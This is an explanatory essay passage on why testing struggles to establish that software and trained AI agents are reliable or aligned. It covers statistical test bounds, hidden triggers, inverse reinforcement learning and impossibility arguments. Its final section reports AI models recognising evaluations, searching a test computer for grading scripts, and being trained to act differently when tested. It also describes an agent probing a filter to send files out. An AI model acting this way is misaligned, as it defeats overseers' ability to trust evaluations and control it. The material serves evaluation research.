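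They also examined two ways to reduce the amount of testing needed. One is to record how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, then extrapolate. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure probability per input was 0.98 after programmers had removed one bug and about 0.0008 after they had removed six. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level once they had removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing.

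The other is to have three teams write the program separately and let the three versions vote. If each version independently fails on one input in a million, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But experiments had shown that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. In the best-known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would produce. Testers also cannot measure the rate of joint failures in a very reliable system, because two versions that fail together once in 10 million hours would probably show no joint failure in 100 years of testing.

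Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, which starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. For an observer with essentially no prior belief, a program that has run for t<sub>0</sub> hours without failing will run for at least t more with probability

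t<sub>0</sub> / (t<sub>0</sub> + t).

When t equals t<sub>0</sub>, the probability is one half. A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another thousand without failure. An even chance of a billion more hours requires a billion hours of testing without failure.

An observer can do better only by starting with a stronger belief. In one version of their model, an observer who gives the program even odds of running for b hours without failure, and then sees it pass t<sub>0</sub> hours of testing, will give it even odds of running for another b + t<sub>0</sub> hours. To reach even odds of a million hours after 1,000 hours of testing, the observer must start with even odds of 999,000, so nearly all of the final confidence comes from the initial belief.

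Software agents are easier to test in bulk than flight computers, because developers can run many copies at once. A million copies could accumulate 3 billion hours in about four months, if someone paid for the computing. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a follow-up to their first paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted that cheaper computers had made very long tests feasible for some systems. The main doubts are then whether the test environment and the oracle can be trusted. Littlewood and Strigini also stressed that they had never proposed a fixed numerical limit to what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

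### Combining tests with prior evidence

Developers usually have some evidence about a program before they test it. They may have proved some of its properties, kept its design simple, or built similar programs that worked. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that such evidence mostly supports the belief that the program has no faults and so will never fail. It is much less useful for judging whether a faulty program fails once in a thousand runs or once in a million.

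Conservative Bayesian inference is a family of methods that use this kind of belief without requiring a complete prior distribution. The assessor states only what they can defend, for example a probability p that the program never fails. The method then uses whichever prior distribution consistent with that statement gives the least favourable conclusion.

Suppose the claim is that the failure rate is below θ. The least favourable distribution puts the whole remaining probability, 1 − p, exactly at θ. A program with a higher rate would have been more likely to fail during testing, and one with a lower rate would satisfy the claim. After N passed tests, the probability that the claim is false is therefore at most

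(1 − p)(1 − θ)<sup>N</sup> / [p + (1 − p)(1 − θ)<sup>N</sup>].

With p = 0.9 and θ = 0.001, 747 passed tests are enough to reduce this to 5%. With p = 0.5, it takes 2,943, and with p = 0 no number of tests helps, because the least favourable observer is certain from the start that the failure rate is θ. (The result is a probability that the claim is false, which the 95% confidence calculated earlier was not.)

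For a target of one failure in a billion hours, starting with p = 0.9 reduces the testing required from 3 billion hours to about 750 million, which is still more than ordinary testing can provide.

Prior evidence helps more with predictions about long use. Suppose an agent has passed 3 million tests and its users will run it 100 million times a day. The formula for an observer with no prior belief gives only a 3% chance of no failures on the first day. But an observer with good reason to think the agent is 90% likely to be free of faults would give it at least a 90% chance of never failing, however long people used it.

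The difficulty is justifying the 90%. Littlewood and Strigini complained that even for ordinary software, nobody systematically records how often a property that someone has "proved" turns out to be false. A developer might point instead to earlier agents from the same training method. In the 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini calculated that after n successes in n attempts, an observer with no prior belief should give the next attempt a probability of success of

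(n + 1) / (n + 2).

Ten successes give 11/12, or about 92%. But to use this figure, the developer would have to know that all ten agents had no unintended goal, which is the kind of claim the tests were supposed to help establish. The new agent would also have to resemble the old ones, and there is no accepted measure of similarity even for ordinary programs.

It can be easier to find evidence that a simple safeguard has no faults than that the agent it restricts has none. Suppose an agent tries to send a file outside the company's network in at most one run in a thousand, and there is a 1% chance that the filter meant to block this has a flaw. Even if a flawed filter never blocked anything, the probability of a file getting out in any given run would be at most one in 100,000. Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the agent's attempts are independent of whether the filter has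 a flaw. They would not be independent if the agent looked for flaws and tried to send files only after finding one.

### When the situation changes

The bound from passed tests rests on four assumptions:

- The tester knows the operational profile and draws the tests from it.
- The tests are independent of one another.
- The oracle recognises every failure.
- The system in use is the same as the system in the tests.

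The assumption about the profile fails for an agent whose unintended goal shows only after its circumstances change. Suppose a CoinRun agent collects the coin in 2,995 levels from the training generator. The tester can correctly conclude that it fails in fewer than one in a thousand such levels. But if users give it levels with the coin in a random place, it may miss the coin about 41% of the time, as the standard agent did in the experiment by Armstrong and colleagues. Both figures can be right because they describe different profiles.

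A tester can allow for a limited shift between the situations in the tests and those in use. If no kind of situation is more than c times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most c times the failure rate in the tests. A bound of one in a thousand becomes one in a hundred when c = 10. No finite c works if a situation occurs in use but never in the tests.

Developers can learn the current profile by recording how people use an agent. Tests drawn from last month's records support a sound conclusion about that month's kind of use, but they are weaker evidence about next month's, especially if the agent is about to receive new permissions or a new group of users. Such changes could also give an unintended goal its first opportunity to affect the agent's behavior.

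Independence is easier to arrange, as long as the tester counts tests correctly. A single episode with 3,000 steps is one test, because each step depends on the ones before it. Failures in use may also be far from independent. If a change to a popular website makes a proxy goal diverge from the intended goal, every copy of the agent could start failing on the same afternoon. The average failure rate over several years might still be low, but it would be a poor guide to how many copies could fail at once.

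The oracle need not become less accurate after a shift, but the bound never covers failures that the oracle misses. The bound also assumes that the system's parameters stay the same. Any further training breaks this assumption, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. Even with unchanged parameters, an agent might respond to signs that it is being tested, in which case its test runs are not a fair sample of its behaviour in use.

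### How wrong an estimate can be

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculates how much a rare trigger can mislead a tester. A trigger is any input on which an unsafe model behaves differently from a safe one, and the two models' outputs are identical on all other inputs. Triggers can be ordinary conditions as well as secret passwords. One of Srivastava's examples is snow, for a self-driving car that is rarely tested in it but whose owner lives where it snows constantly.

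The tester runs the model on m inputs, drawn independently from the test distribution, and then estimates its risk, meaning its average loss in use. The result uses three other quantities:

- ε is an upper limit on the probability that a test input is a trigger.
- δ is a lower limit on the probability that an input in use is a trigger.
- L is the difference between the model's average loss on triggers and on other inputs, where every loss is between 0 and 1.

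Whatever method the tester uses to make the estimate, its expected error for at least one of the two models is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>.

In the proof, the risks of the two models differ by at least δL, so an estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint is off by at least δL/2. With probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>, no test input is a trigger. The safe and unsafe models then give identical results, so a tester who considers them equally likely can only guess, and is on the wrong side half the time. Multiplying δL/2 by ½ and by (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup> gives the bound.

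Let ε be one in a million, m = 100,000, δ = 0.1 and L = 1. The tests miss every trigger with probability about 0.905, so the expected error is at least 0.025 × 0.905, or about 0.023. If the safe model never fails and the unsafe one always fails on triggers, their true failure rates in use are 0 and 0.1. A tester who ignored the tests and always answered 0.05 would be off by 0.05 in both cases.

By the earlier formula, 100,000 passed tests justify 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3 in 100,000. This bound holds for the unsafe model on the test distribution, where it fails on one input in a million, but in use it fails on one in ten. The tester would need about 3 million tests from the test distribution to have a 95% chance of encountering at least one trigger.

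This is a worst-case result. Srivastava does not claim that models like this are common, and a tester with good reason to think them rare can expect a smaller error on average. If only 1% of models had such a trigger, always answering 0 would give an average error of 0.001. The paper is a preprint by a single author, but this part uses a standard statistical argument that readers can check.

The assumption that matters most in practice is that the tester only samples inputs from a fixed distribution. A tester who moves the coin or drives the car to the mountains is choosing inputs instead. Srivastava's bound for testers who choose each input based on earlier results is much lower, (εL/4)(1 − mε), or about 0.0000002 with the same numbers. The bound is this low because the proof places the triggers at random among all possible inputs, which makes them as rare in use as in the tests. The bound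 therefore doesn't show that a tester who searches for the trigger would be badly wrong, or that the search would succeed.

Srivastava also proves that, under standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, someone with secret information could trigger unsafe behaviour in a model after deployment, and testers without that information could not feasibly detect this behaviour from the model's outputs.

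## Goals that agree on every test

Testing can be used to rule out explanations of an agent's behaviour as well as to count failures. If two explanations predict different actions in some situation, running the agent there will contradict at least one of them. A tester can therefore list the goals an agent might have and look for situations in which those goals would lead to different actions. Very few tests can be enough to distinguish the listed goals, but goals not on the list may fit all the results.

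### Inferring a program from its tests

In 1983, Weyuker proposed judging a test set by the program that a learner infers from its examples. Bergadano and Gunetti describe two weaker forms of this requirement. A test set is program adequate if the inferred program is equivalent to the tested program, and specification adequate if the inferred program is equivalent to the specification. Weyuker's full requirement, inference adequacy, requires both.

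Fraser and Walkinshaw's *Behaviourally Adequate Software Testing* shows how this differs from coverage. Its example is a program that calculates body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) and returns one of five categories. "Normal" should end at 25, but the programmer typed 21. Five tests with indices of about 17.5, 20.8, 26.2, 31.1 and 43.0 follow every path through the program, and all five pass. Even a learner who knew that the program compares the index with four cut-offs could only place the second cut-off between 20.8 and 26.2, a range that includes both 21 and 25. A test at 23 would narrow the range and expose the fault.

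Bergadano and Gunetti turned the idea into a way of generating tests. The tester supplies a finite set of alternative programs. A computer picks an alternative that fits all the results so far, searches for an input on which that program differs from P, and adds the input to the tests. It repeats this until every alternative that still fits is equivalent to P.

They also required the learner to detect when it has finished. A learner that keeps trying inputs and guesses "correct" until a test fails would not qualify, because it never reaches a point where its tests guarantee that the program is correct. A tester using Bougé's ever larger test sets has the same problem.

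Program adequacy does not require a specification, which makes it attractive for trained agents. If a tester can infer from the results that an agent always runs to the end wall, they can compare that one description with what the designers wanted instead of judging thousands of episodes separately.

### Approximate inference

Exact inference is rarely practical, so Walkinshaw's *Assessing Test Adequacy for Black-Box Systems without Specifications* (2011) uses a statistical standard from machine learning. *Beyond Pass/Fail* (2025), a survey of testing methods based on learned models, lists the system Walkinshaw tested as a simulated SSH client (a program for logging in to remote computers).

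In Fraser and Walkinshaw's version, a generator produces a test set A, and a learning tool infers a model from the results. The same generator then produces a second test set, B. If the model mispredicts less than a fraction ε of B, then A counts as approximately adequate. If this happens in at least a fraction 1 − δ of repeated experiments, the generator's test sets are "probably approximately adequate".

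Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* that this is circular, because there is no reason to trust B more than A. In CoinRun, for example, if both sets come from the training generator, the coin is always beside the end wall, so the model "the agent goes to the coin" predicts every episode in B correctly. The method would then accept both the test set and the wrong description of the agent's goal.

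Walkinshaw and colleagues also point out that for many programs nobody has a suitable learning algorithm, so they predict which code the tests will run instead of what the program will output. This gives an upper limit on the number of random tests needed before further tests add almost no coverage. They checked this limit on 7,198 Java units and a simulated self-driving car. But code coverage provides very little information about a neural network.

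### Many rewards for one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterised all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal, and found that there are usually many.

Suppose an agent moves between a finite number of states, and let R list the reward for each state. For an action a, let P<sub>a</sub> be the matrix of probabilities that a leads from one state to another, and let P<sub>π</sub> be the same matrix for the actions that policy π chooses. Let γ, between 0 and 1, be the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. As Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the theorem, π is optimal for R if and only if, for every action a,

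(P<sub>π</sub> − P<sub>a</sub>)(I − γP<sub>π</sub>)<sup>−1</sup>R ≥ 0.

The product (I − γP<sub>π</sub>)<sup>−1</sup>R gives the long-run value of each state under the policy. The inequality therefore means that in every state, no other action leads to more valuable states on average than the policy's action does.

Take a corridor of three squares with rewards R<sub>1</sub>, R<sub>2</sub> and R<sub>3</sub> from left to right. The agent moves one square at a time, or stays where it is if it walks into an end. With γ = 0.9, always going right is optimal exactly when

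R<sub>2</sub> ≤ R<sub>3</sub> and R<sub>1</sub> ≤ 0.1R<sub>2</sub> + 0.9R<sub>3</sub>.

The rewards (0, 0, 1), (1, 2, 3) and (0.8, 0, 1) all satisfy both conditions. An observer who saw only this corridor could not tell agents with these rewards apart. If someone blocked the right-hand square, an agent with rewards (1, 2, 3) would stay in the middle, while one with (0.8, 0, 1) would go left.

The rewards (0, 0, 0) also satisfy the conditions, because every policy is optimal for an agent that gets the same reward everywhere.

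### When the ambiguity shrinks

Amin and Singh distinguish between ambiguity that experiments can remove and ambiguity that they cannot. Experiments cannot reveal whether every reward has been multiplied by the same positive number or increased by the same constant, because neither change affects which policies are optimal. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3) and (0, 0.5, 1) express the same preferences. No number of experiments can rule out a constant reward either, because an indifferent agent might happen to do whatever the observer saw.

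New environments can remove the rest. Suppose the experimenter replaces the corridor with two buttons that work the same way from every square. The safe button moves the agent to the left-hand square. The risky button moves it to the right-hand square with probability p and to the middle otherwise. An agent with rewards (0.8, 0, 1) prefers the risky button when p is above 0.8 and the safe button when p is below that. If the experimenter knows that the left-hand reward lies between the other two, they can locate it to within about 0.001 on this scale by testing ten values of p, each chosen to halve the remaining range.

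Amin and Singh proved that a logarithmic number of environments is enough in general if the experimenter can choose any transition probabilities on a fixed set of states and actions. When only certain environments are available, they showed that repeatedly choosing the most informative one is close to the best strategy. These results assume the agent always acts optimally for its reward.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study entropy-regularised agents, which get an added bonus for keeping their choices random. For a single environment, they characterise all the rewards that produce a given policy. They also show that an observer can recover the reward, up to an added constant, from behaviour under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

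Randomness in an agent's choices can show an observer how much more it values one option than another. In a one-step choice, an agent trained with an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, picks each option with probability proportional to exp(R/λ), where R is the option's reward and λ is the strength of the bonus. If it picks a coin three times as often as a gem, the coin's reward is higher by λ ln 3. If it always picked the coin, the observer would learn that it preferred the coin, but not by how much. This calculation works only if the agent's choices follow that formula.

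### Goals and planning errors

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped the assumption that the observer knows how an agent turns its reward into actions. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which maps reward functions to policies. The pair explains a policy π if p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof takes one step, because p can be the planner that ignores its input and always returns π.

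This ambiguity remains even if the observer knows the whole policy, and adding more environments does not necessarily remove it. It also affects machines that try to serve a person's preferences. A policy's regret is the reward it loses compared with the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that, for any policy the machine follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the highest regret possible for any policy and any reward function.

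One might hope to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and argue that three useless ones are about as simple as possible:

- The agent has no preferences, and its planner always returns π.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for whatever action π takes and 0 for any other, and it maximises its immediate reward.
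- The agent gets a reward of −1 for whatever action π takes and 0 for any other, and it minimises its immediate reward.

Any explanation of π contains enough information to reproduce π, so it cannot be much shorter than a description of π. These three explanations add almost nothing to that description. Reversing the signs in a sensible explanation gives another explanation of similar complexity. For example, an agent that seeks the end wall and plans well behaves exactly like an agent whose goal is to avoid the end wall but which always chooses the worst plan for that goal. Armstrong and Mindermann call their arguments about simplicity "semi-formal" because the arguments depend on choosing a reasonable programming language for measuring length. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about the planner or the reward that no amount of observation can supply.

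How much this matters depends on what the tester wants to know. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post by one of the paper's authors, compares the problem to having two physical theories that make exactly the same predictions. No data will ever favour one over the other, and a physicist can use either. A tester who only wants to know what an agent will do can take the same attitude. If "unintended goal" means an outcome that the agent competently pursues, the tester has already made an assumption about the planner and can set aside the agent that hates walls and plans badly.

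Developers who intend to change the agent need to care which goal it has. A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin might be seeking the wall, or it might be seeking the coin and wrongly expecting it to be at the wall. Both explanations can predict the same action in every level. But if the developers gave the agent a reliable map of the coin's location, a coin-seeking agent might start collecting the coin, while a wall-seeking agent would continue to the wall.

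### A table of rival goals

Suppose a tester assumes that a CoinRun agent plans competently and wants to know only its goal. The table uses simplified levels in which the agent starts on the left with no wall behind it. Side platforms are off the route to the right-hand end, so the agent does not reach them by accident. Each entry shows where an agent with that goal would go first.

| Level | Coin | Right-hand end | Nearest wall | Nearest yellow object |
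|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Coin beside the end wall | End | End | End | End |
| 2. Coin on a side platform | Platform | End | End | Platform |
| 3. Coin beside the end wall, another wall halfway | End | End | Halfway | End |
| 4. Coin on a side platform, another wall halfway | Platform | End | Halfway | Platform |
| 5. Coin beside the end wall, yellow flower on a side platform | End | End | End | Platform |

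The tester has thought of the first three goals but not of the yellow object. Level 1, which is like the training levels, doesn't separate any of the three. Level 2 separates the coin from the other two, and level 3 separates the nearest wall from the other two. Level 4 gives a different result for each of the three, so one run is enough to distinguish them.

An agent that heads for the nearest yellow object would go to the platform in level 4, and the tester would wrongly conclude that it wants the coin. The agent passes levels 1 to 4 because the coin is the only yellow object in them. Level 5 would expose it, but the three goals on the tester's list all lead to the end wall there, so the tester would consider level 5 as uninformative as level 1. Bergadano and Gunetti's procedure would not look for a level like it either, because it only searches for inputs that rule out alternatives on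 the list.

Amin and Singh's result has the same limit, because the experimenter fixes the set of states in advance. If the states include only the positions of the agent, the coin and the walls, no reward function on them can represent a preference for yellow objects.

Varying the levels at random can reveal a goal the tester hadn't thought of. If one random level in 50 has a yellow object closer than the coin, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of 150 levels will have one. The tester doesn't have to suspect that colour matters, but the generator must be able to place yellow objects other than the coin.

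However many levels the tester runs, at least one rival goal fits the results. An agent could pursue the coin in exactly those levels and the end wall in all others. A less contrived example would be an agent that collects the coin only when it sees signs of a test. The tester needs some reason to believe that training does not produce such agents.

### Soundness, completeness and tractability

In the preprint *No Certificate for Alignment*, independent researcher Agarwal (2026) uses the surviving rival in a general argument against certifying AI systems. Agarwal treats a system as a function from inputs to outputs, gives it an alignment score between 0 and 1, and counts it as aligned if the score reaches a stated pass mark. A verification procedure classifies a system as aligned or misaligned. As with an oracle, the procedure is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, and complete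 if it never rejects an aligned one. It is tractable if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the system.

A procedure can easily have two of these properties without the third. One that always answers "aligned" is complete and tractable, and one that always answers "unaligned" is sound and tractable. Agarwal argues that no procedure can have all three when the definition of alignment covers an unlimited range of inputs, and gives two separate reasons.

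The "semantic barrier" is computational. Agarwal relies on a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues that checking even simple linear properties is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive input and otherwise output 0. No algorithm can do this quickly for every such network unless fast algorithms also exist for a large family of famously hard problems. A network with 300 ReLU neurons has up to 2<sup>300</sup> patterns of active and inactive neurons. The network is linear within each pattern, so a single pattern is easy to check, but a verifier may have to check a huge number of them.

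For systems that can carry out any computation, Agarwal uses Rice's theorem. It says that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all computable functions have the property or none do. To see why, suppose an algorithm could decide whether any agent is safe, and that an agent that never acts counts as safe. Take any program M, and build an agent that first runs M and, if M stops, behaves like a known unsafe agent. This agent is unsafe exactly when M stops, so the algorithm would solve the halting problem. (If inactivity counts as unsafe, the agent can imitate a known safe agent instead.)

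Rice's theorem concerns what a program does, not how it is written. For example, an algorithm can easily check whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, as Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, also a preprint.

Agarwal's "statistical barrier" comes from limited information, because a tractable procedure can run a system on only finitely many inputs. Suppose that for any finite set of inputs, some aligned system and some misaligned system give the same outputs. The procedure must then give both systems the same verdict. If it is sound, it never accepts a misaligned system, so it must reject both. It is therefore incomplete, because it rejects an aligned system.

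This proof applies only to procedures that learn about a system by running it. Agarwal's definition also allows a procedure to take the whole system as input and read its parameters, but the proof does not cover that case. The statistical barrier therefore applies to testing, but not to every kind of verification.

### One query at the boundary

Agarwal illustrates both barriers with a simple family of systems. Each receives a number x between 0 and 1, and outputs 1 if x is greater than its parameter θ and 0 otherwise. A system is aligned if θ is at most 0.05, which means it outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs. The systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two values, so a tester who never tries such an input cannot tell the aligned system from the misaligned one.

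But the tester knows that the boundary is at 0.05 and can try x = 0.05. If the output is 1, then θ is less than 0.05 and the system is aligned. If the output is 0, then θ is at least 0.05, and the system is misaligned unless θ is exactly 0.05. One query therefore classifies every system in the family correctly except the one with θ = 0.05. If "aligned" had been defined as "θ is less than 0.05", the same query would have been sound, complete and very fast.

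Agarwal also proves that for any n queries, there is a boundary for which a sound tester wrongly rejects all the aligned systems in an interval of length at least 1/(2(n + 1)). The proof places the boundary in the middle of the widest gap between the queries after the tester has chosen them, but a tester normally learns what counts as aligned before testing. In the example, a tester could certify all but one of the aligned systems with the single query at 0.05, and none of them with queries at 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9.

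The example is easy because the tester knows that each system switches once, from 0 to 1. Suppose instead that the system could be any function from the same inputs to 0 or 1. A function could then output 1 on every input the tester tries and 0 everywhere else, so no finite set of queries could establish that it outputs 1 on 95% of inputs. Agarwal's statistical barrier therefore depends on the assumption that the class of possible systems is this rich. (As printed, the assumption requires only that two systems with the same test results have different alignment scores. The proof needs something stronger, that one passes and the other fails.)

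A tester who cannot choose a single decisive query can still concentrate on the inputs that matter most. Nayebi (2026) makes a similar recommendation, based on a different model, in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*. When the range of tasks is large and the sample is finite, rare, high-loss states receive too few tests, so Nayebi argues that oversight should target safety-critical parts of the range instead of covering it evenly.

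Agarwal also reports an experiment on a trained network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons. The network was supposed to output at least 0.5 throughout a square region. A fast, sound method called interval bound propagation certified a smaller square covering 49% of the region, but did not certify squares covering 64% or more. Agarwal takes this to confirm the impossibility result.

The experiment is weak evidence for it. The network was right on only 95% of a grid of test points, so it may have violated the property somewhere in the region, in which case refusing a certificate was correct. An exact check would also have been easy. Each of the 32 hidden neurons switches on or off along a straight line, and these lines divide the plane into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so a computer could check them all almost immediately.

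### Replies to the impossibility results

One reply is that these theorems concern the worst case and are little guide to typical trained systems. If checking networks is NP-hard, any fast method must fail on some networks, but a particular trained network may not be one of them. Agarwal accepts that sound and complete solvers such as Reluplex and Marabou are practical for moderate-sized components, including embedded controllers, although their running time can grow exponentially.

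This is a good answer for a small controller with an exact requirement. But a language model is far larger, and "has no unintended goal" is not a linear condition on its outputs. To rely on typical behaviour, developers would also need evidence of what training typically produces. The CoinRun table is missing a hypothesis about this.

One could also reply that Rice's theorem does not apply to bounded machines. Agarwal agrees that a deployed language model with a fixed context window and limited numerical precision cannot perform every computation in the sense the theorem requires. In principle, a computer could run such a model on every possible input, but there are far too many to try, even among inputs only ten word fragments long.

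In 2025, Melo and colleagues proposed that developers avoid undecidability by building only systems that always halt and are made from verified parts. Gumbau Mezquita objects that checking one finite system does not help with a system that modifies itself, because the guarantee must also cover whatever it becomes. The objection uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary logical statement holds in every finite structure. The objection matters if the modified system can grow without limit, but not for an agent with fixed parameters and a fixed amount of memory.

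Correct parts also do not guarantee a correct whole. Verifying both neurons of the corridor agent would not show whether it was heading for the coin or the wall, because that depended on the weights connecting the neurons to the action. Some properties do carry over from parts to wholes. For example, if no part of a system can open a network connection, and the parts cannot create one together, the system cannot send a file out. Designers would need a similar argument to verify an agent's goal from its parts.

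### Does the argument prove too much?

None of these theorems is specific to AI. Rice's theorem applies to programs in general, and Bergadano and Gunetti had to work around the undecidability of program equivalence in ordinary software. For any finite test set, somebody could write a payroll program that passes every test and pays the wrong amount on an untested date. If this showed that nobody can certify an AI system, it would also show that nobody can certify payroll software.

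Agarwal contrasts AI systems with sorting algorithms, which people accept because someone has proved that they put every list in order. But Rice's theorem also rules out an algorithm that decides, for every program, whether it sorts correctly. People can still prove a particular sorting program correct because its author wrote it in a way that makes a proof possible. The theorems don't rule out such a proof for a particular agent either, and a developer who wants to certify one agent doesn't need a procedure that works for all of them.

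Programs and trained agents differ in the evidence available for ruling out the rivals. A reviewer who suspects that a payroll program treats one date differently can search its text for dates. Someone who suspects that an agent wants yellow objects instead of coins can add level 5 to the tests, but has no comparable text to search for goals that nobody has suspected. Reading the agent's weights might eventually serve that purpose. Checking 529 pieces would be enough for Agarwal's network of 32 neurons, because someone had already stated exactly what its output should be.

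## Systems that behave differently when tested

Test adequacy theory depends on the assumption, seldom stated, that a program handles an input the same way in testing and in use. OK(d) means that the program's output on input d is correct, and a tester checks this by running the program on d. If the output also depends on whether the program is being tested, one run on d cannot establish OK(d).

Suppose a leap-year program checks the name of the computer it runs on. On the tester's computer it applies the full calendar rule, and on any other computer it omits the century rule. The tester tries 400 consecutive years, gets the right answer for each, and concludes that the program is right for every year. A customer then enters 1900 on another computer, and the program wrongly reports a leap year.

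The computer's name is also an input, so a full test would have to include a run on a customer's computer, or on one that the program cannot distinguish from it.

### The Volkswagen emissions software

Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. In a laboratory emissions test, a car stands on rollers while the driver follows a published schedule of speeds, so the wheels turn but the steering wheel hardly moves. According to a notice the US Environmental Protection Agency sent the company in September 2015, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running to determine whether a test was in progress. The emission controls worked fully during a test but less well on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

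Repeating the standard laboratory test would never have exposed the discrepancy between laboratory and road emissions. Researchers at West Virginia University found it by putting portable instruments in cars and driving them on ordinary roads, without needing to read the software or suspect a cheat. In 2014 they reported emissions of 15 to 35 times the limit for one Volkswagen and 5 to 20 times for another, although both cars had met the limit on rollers. A BMW they also drove was mostly within the limit, so road driving alone could not explain the result.

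Engineers wrote Volkswagen's software to behave differently during emissions tests, but a trained model can learn to behave differently when tested without anyone intending it. Training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well in the training environments, which often resemble tests. If responding to signs of a test slightly improves the score, training will tend to produce a policy that responds to them.

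### Agents that no test in the regime can separate

In February 2026, Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, set out what a tester can infer about such an agent. An evaluation regime E is a finite testing procedure, and H<sub>E</sub> is the set of interaction histories it can produce. A hypothesis θ describes how the agent would behave in every possible history, including those outside H<sub>E</sub>. Under θ, the agent takes action a with probability

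π<sub>θ</sub>(a | h, z),

where h is the history so far and z is a signal that carries some information about whether a test is under way. The signal can be unreliable, and it need not be an explicit announcement. The format of a prompt could be enough. The indistinguishability set of θ contains every hypothesis that would produce the same distribution of test results as θ.

The theorem assumes that the tester sees behaviour only in H<sub>E</sub>, that the agent's behaviour can depend on z, and that two different hypotheses agree throughout H<sub>E</sub> but disagree elsewhere. No test confined to H<sub>E</sub> can then tell the two hypotheses apart. In the proof, the probability of each observed history is the product of the probabilities of the tester's moves and the agent's actions, averaged over z. The agent's action probabilities in H<sub>E</sub> are the same under both hypotheses, so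 the probability of each observed history is also the same.

Most of the conclusion follows from the third assumption. The proof would work even without a signal that a test is under way, since two hypotheses could also disagree about an ordinary situation that nobody tested. The signal matters when the tester adds more tests. A CoinRun agent that always runs to the end wall fails once the tester moves the coin. An agent that goes for the coin when it detects a sign of a test, and otherwise runs to the wall, passes that level too if the level contains the sign.

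Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far behaviour can differ. Let I be the mutual information, in natural units, between what the agent observes and whether it is in testing or in use, with both equally likely. Let V be the largest difference between testing and use in the probability of any set of actions. Then

V ≤ √(2I).

If the agent's observations are a single yes-or-no sign that identifies the setting correctly 55% of the time, I is about 0.005 and V is at most 0.10. If the sign is right 80% of the time, the limit on V rises to 0.62. These limits hold whatever goal the agent has, which gives testers a reason to make tests hard to recognise. But 0.10 is far too high for a catastrophic action, and reducing the limit to 0.001 requires a sign that is right no more than about 50.05% of the time.

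To show that a model can behave differently when tested, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to output one label when its instructions indicate a test and another when they indicate ordinary use. On prompts it had not seen in training, it chose the intended label every time. When the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning, it chose the intended label in only 459 of 2,880 cases (15.9%) and gave neither label in two thirds of the 2,880. It gave the test label 458 times when the new wording indicated a test and 501 times when it indicated ordinary use, so it was responding to particular phrases and had learned nothing general about tests.

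The experiment shows that a network can learn a policy of behaving differently when tested. Santos-Grueiro takes this as evidence that a preference for simple solutions does not prevent such policies. But the experiment rewarded the policy directly, so it gives little evidence of how often such policies arise without that reward.

### How often models recognise a test

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, has found that models sometimes remark unprompted that they are being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, recalls that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the first model Apollo saw do this, in perhaps 1 or 2% of cases. In September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Some models also searched the test computer for the script that would grade them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya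 (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied how this kind of reasoning grows during training aimed at capabilities.

Later models recognise tests more often. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often said that the scenarios were tests (Willison, 2025). An outside evaluator declined to assess another model's alignment for the same reason, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). In November 2026, OpenAI stated in its documentation that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) describes similar findings for the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

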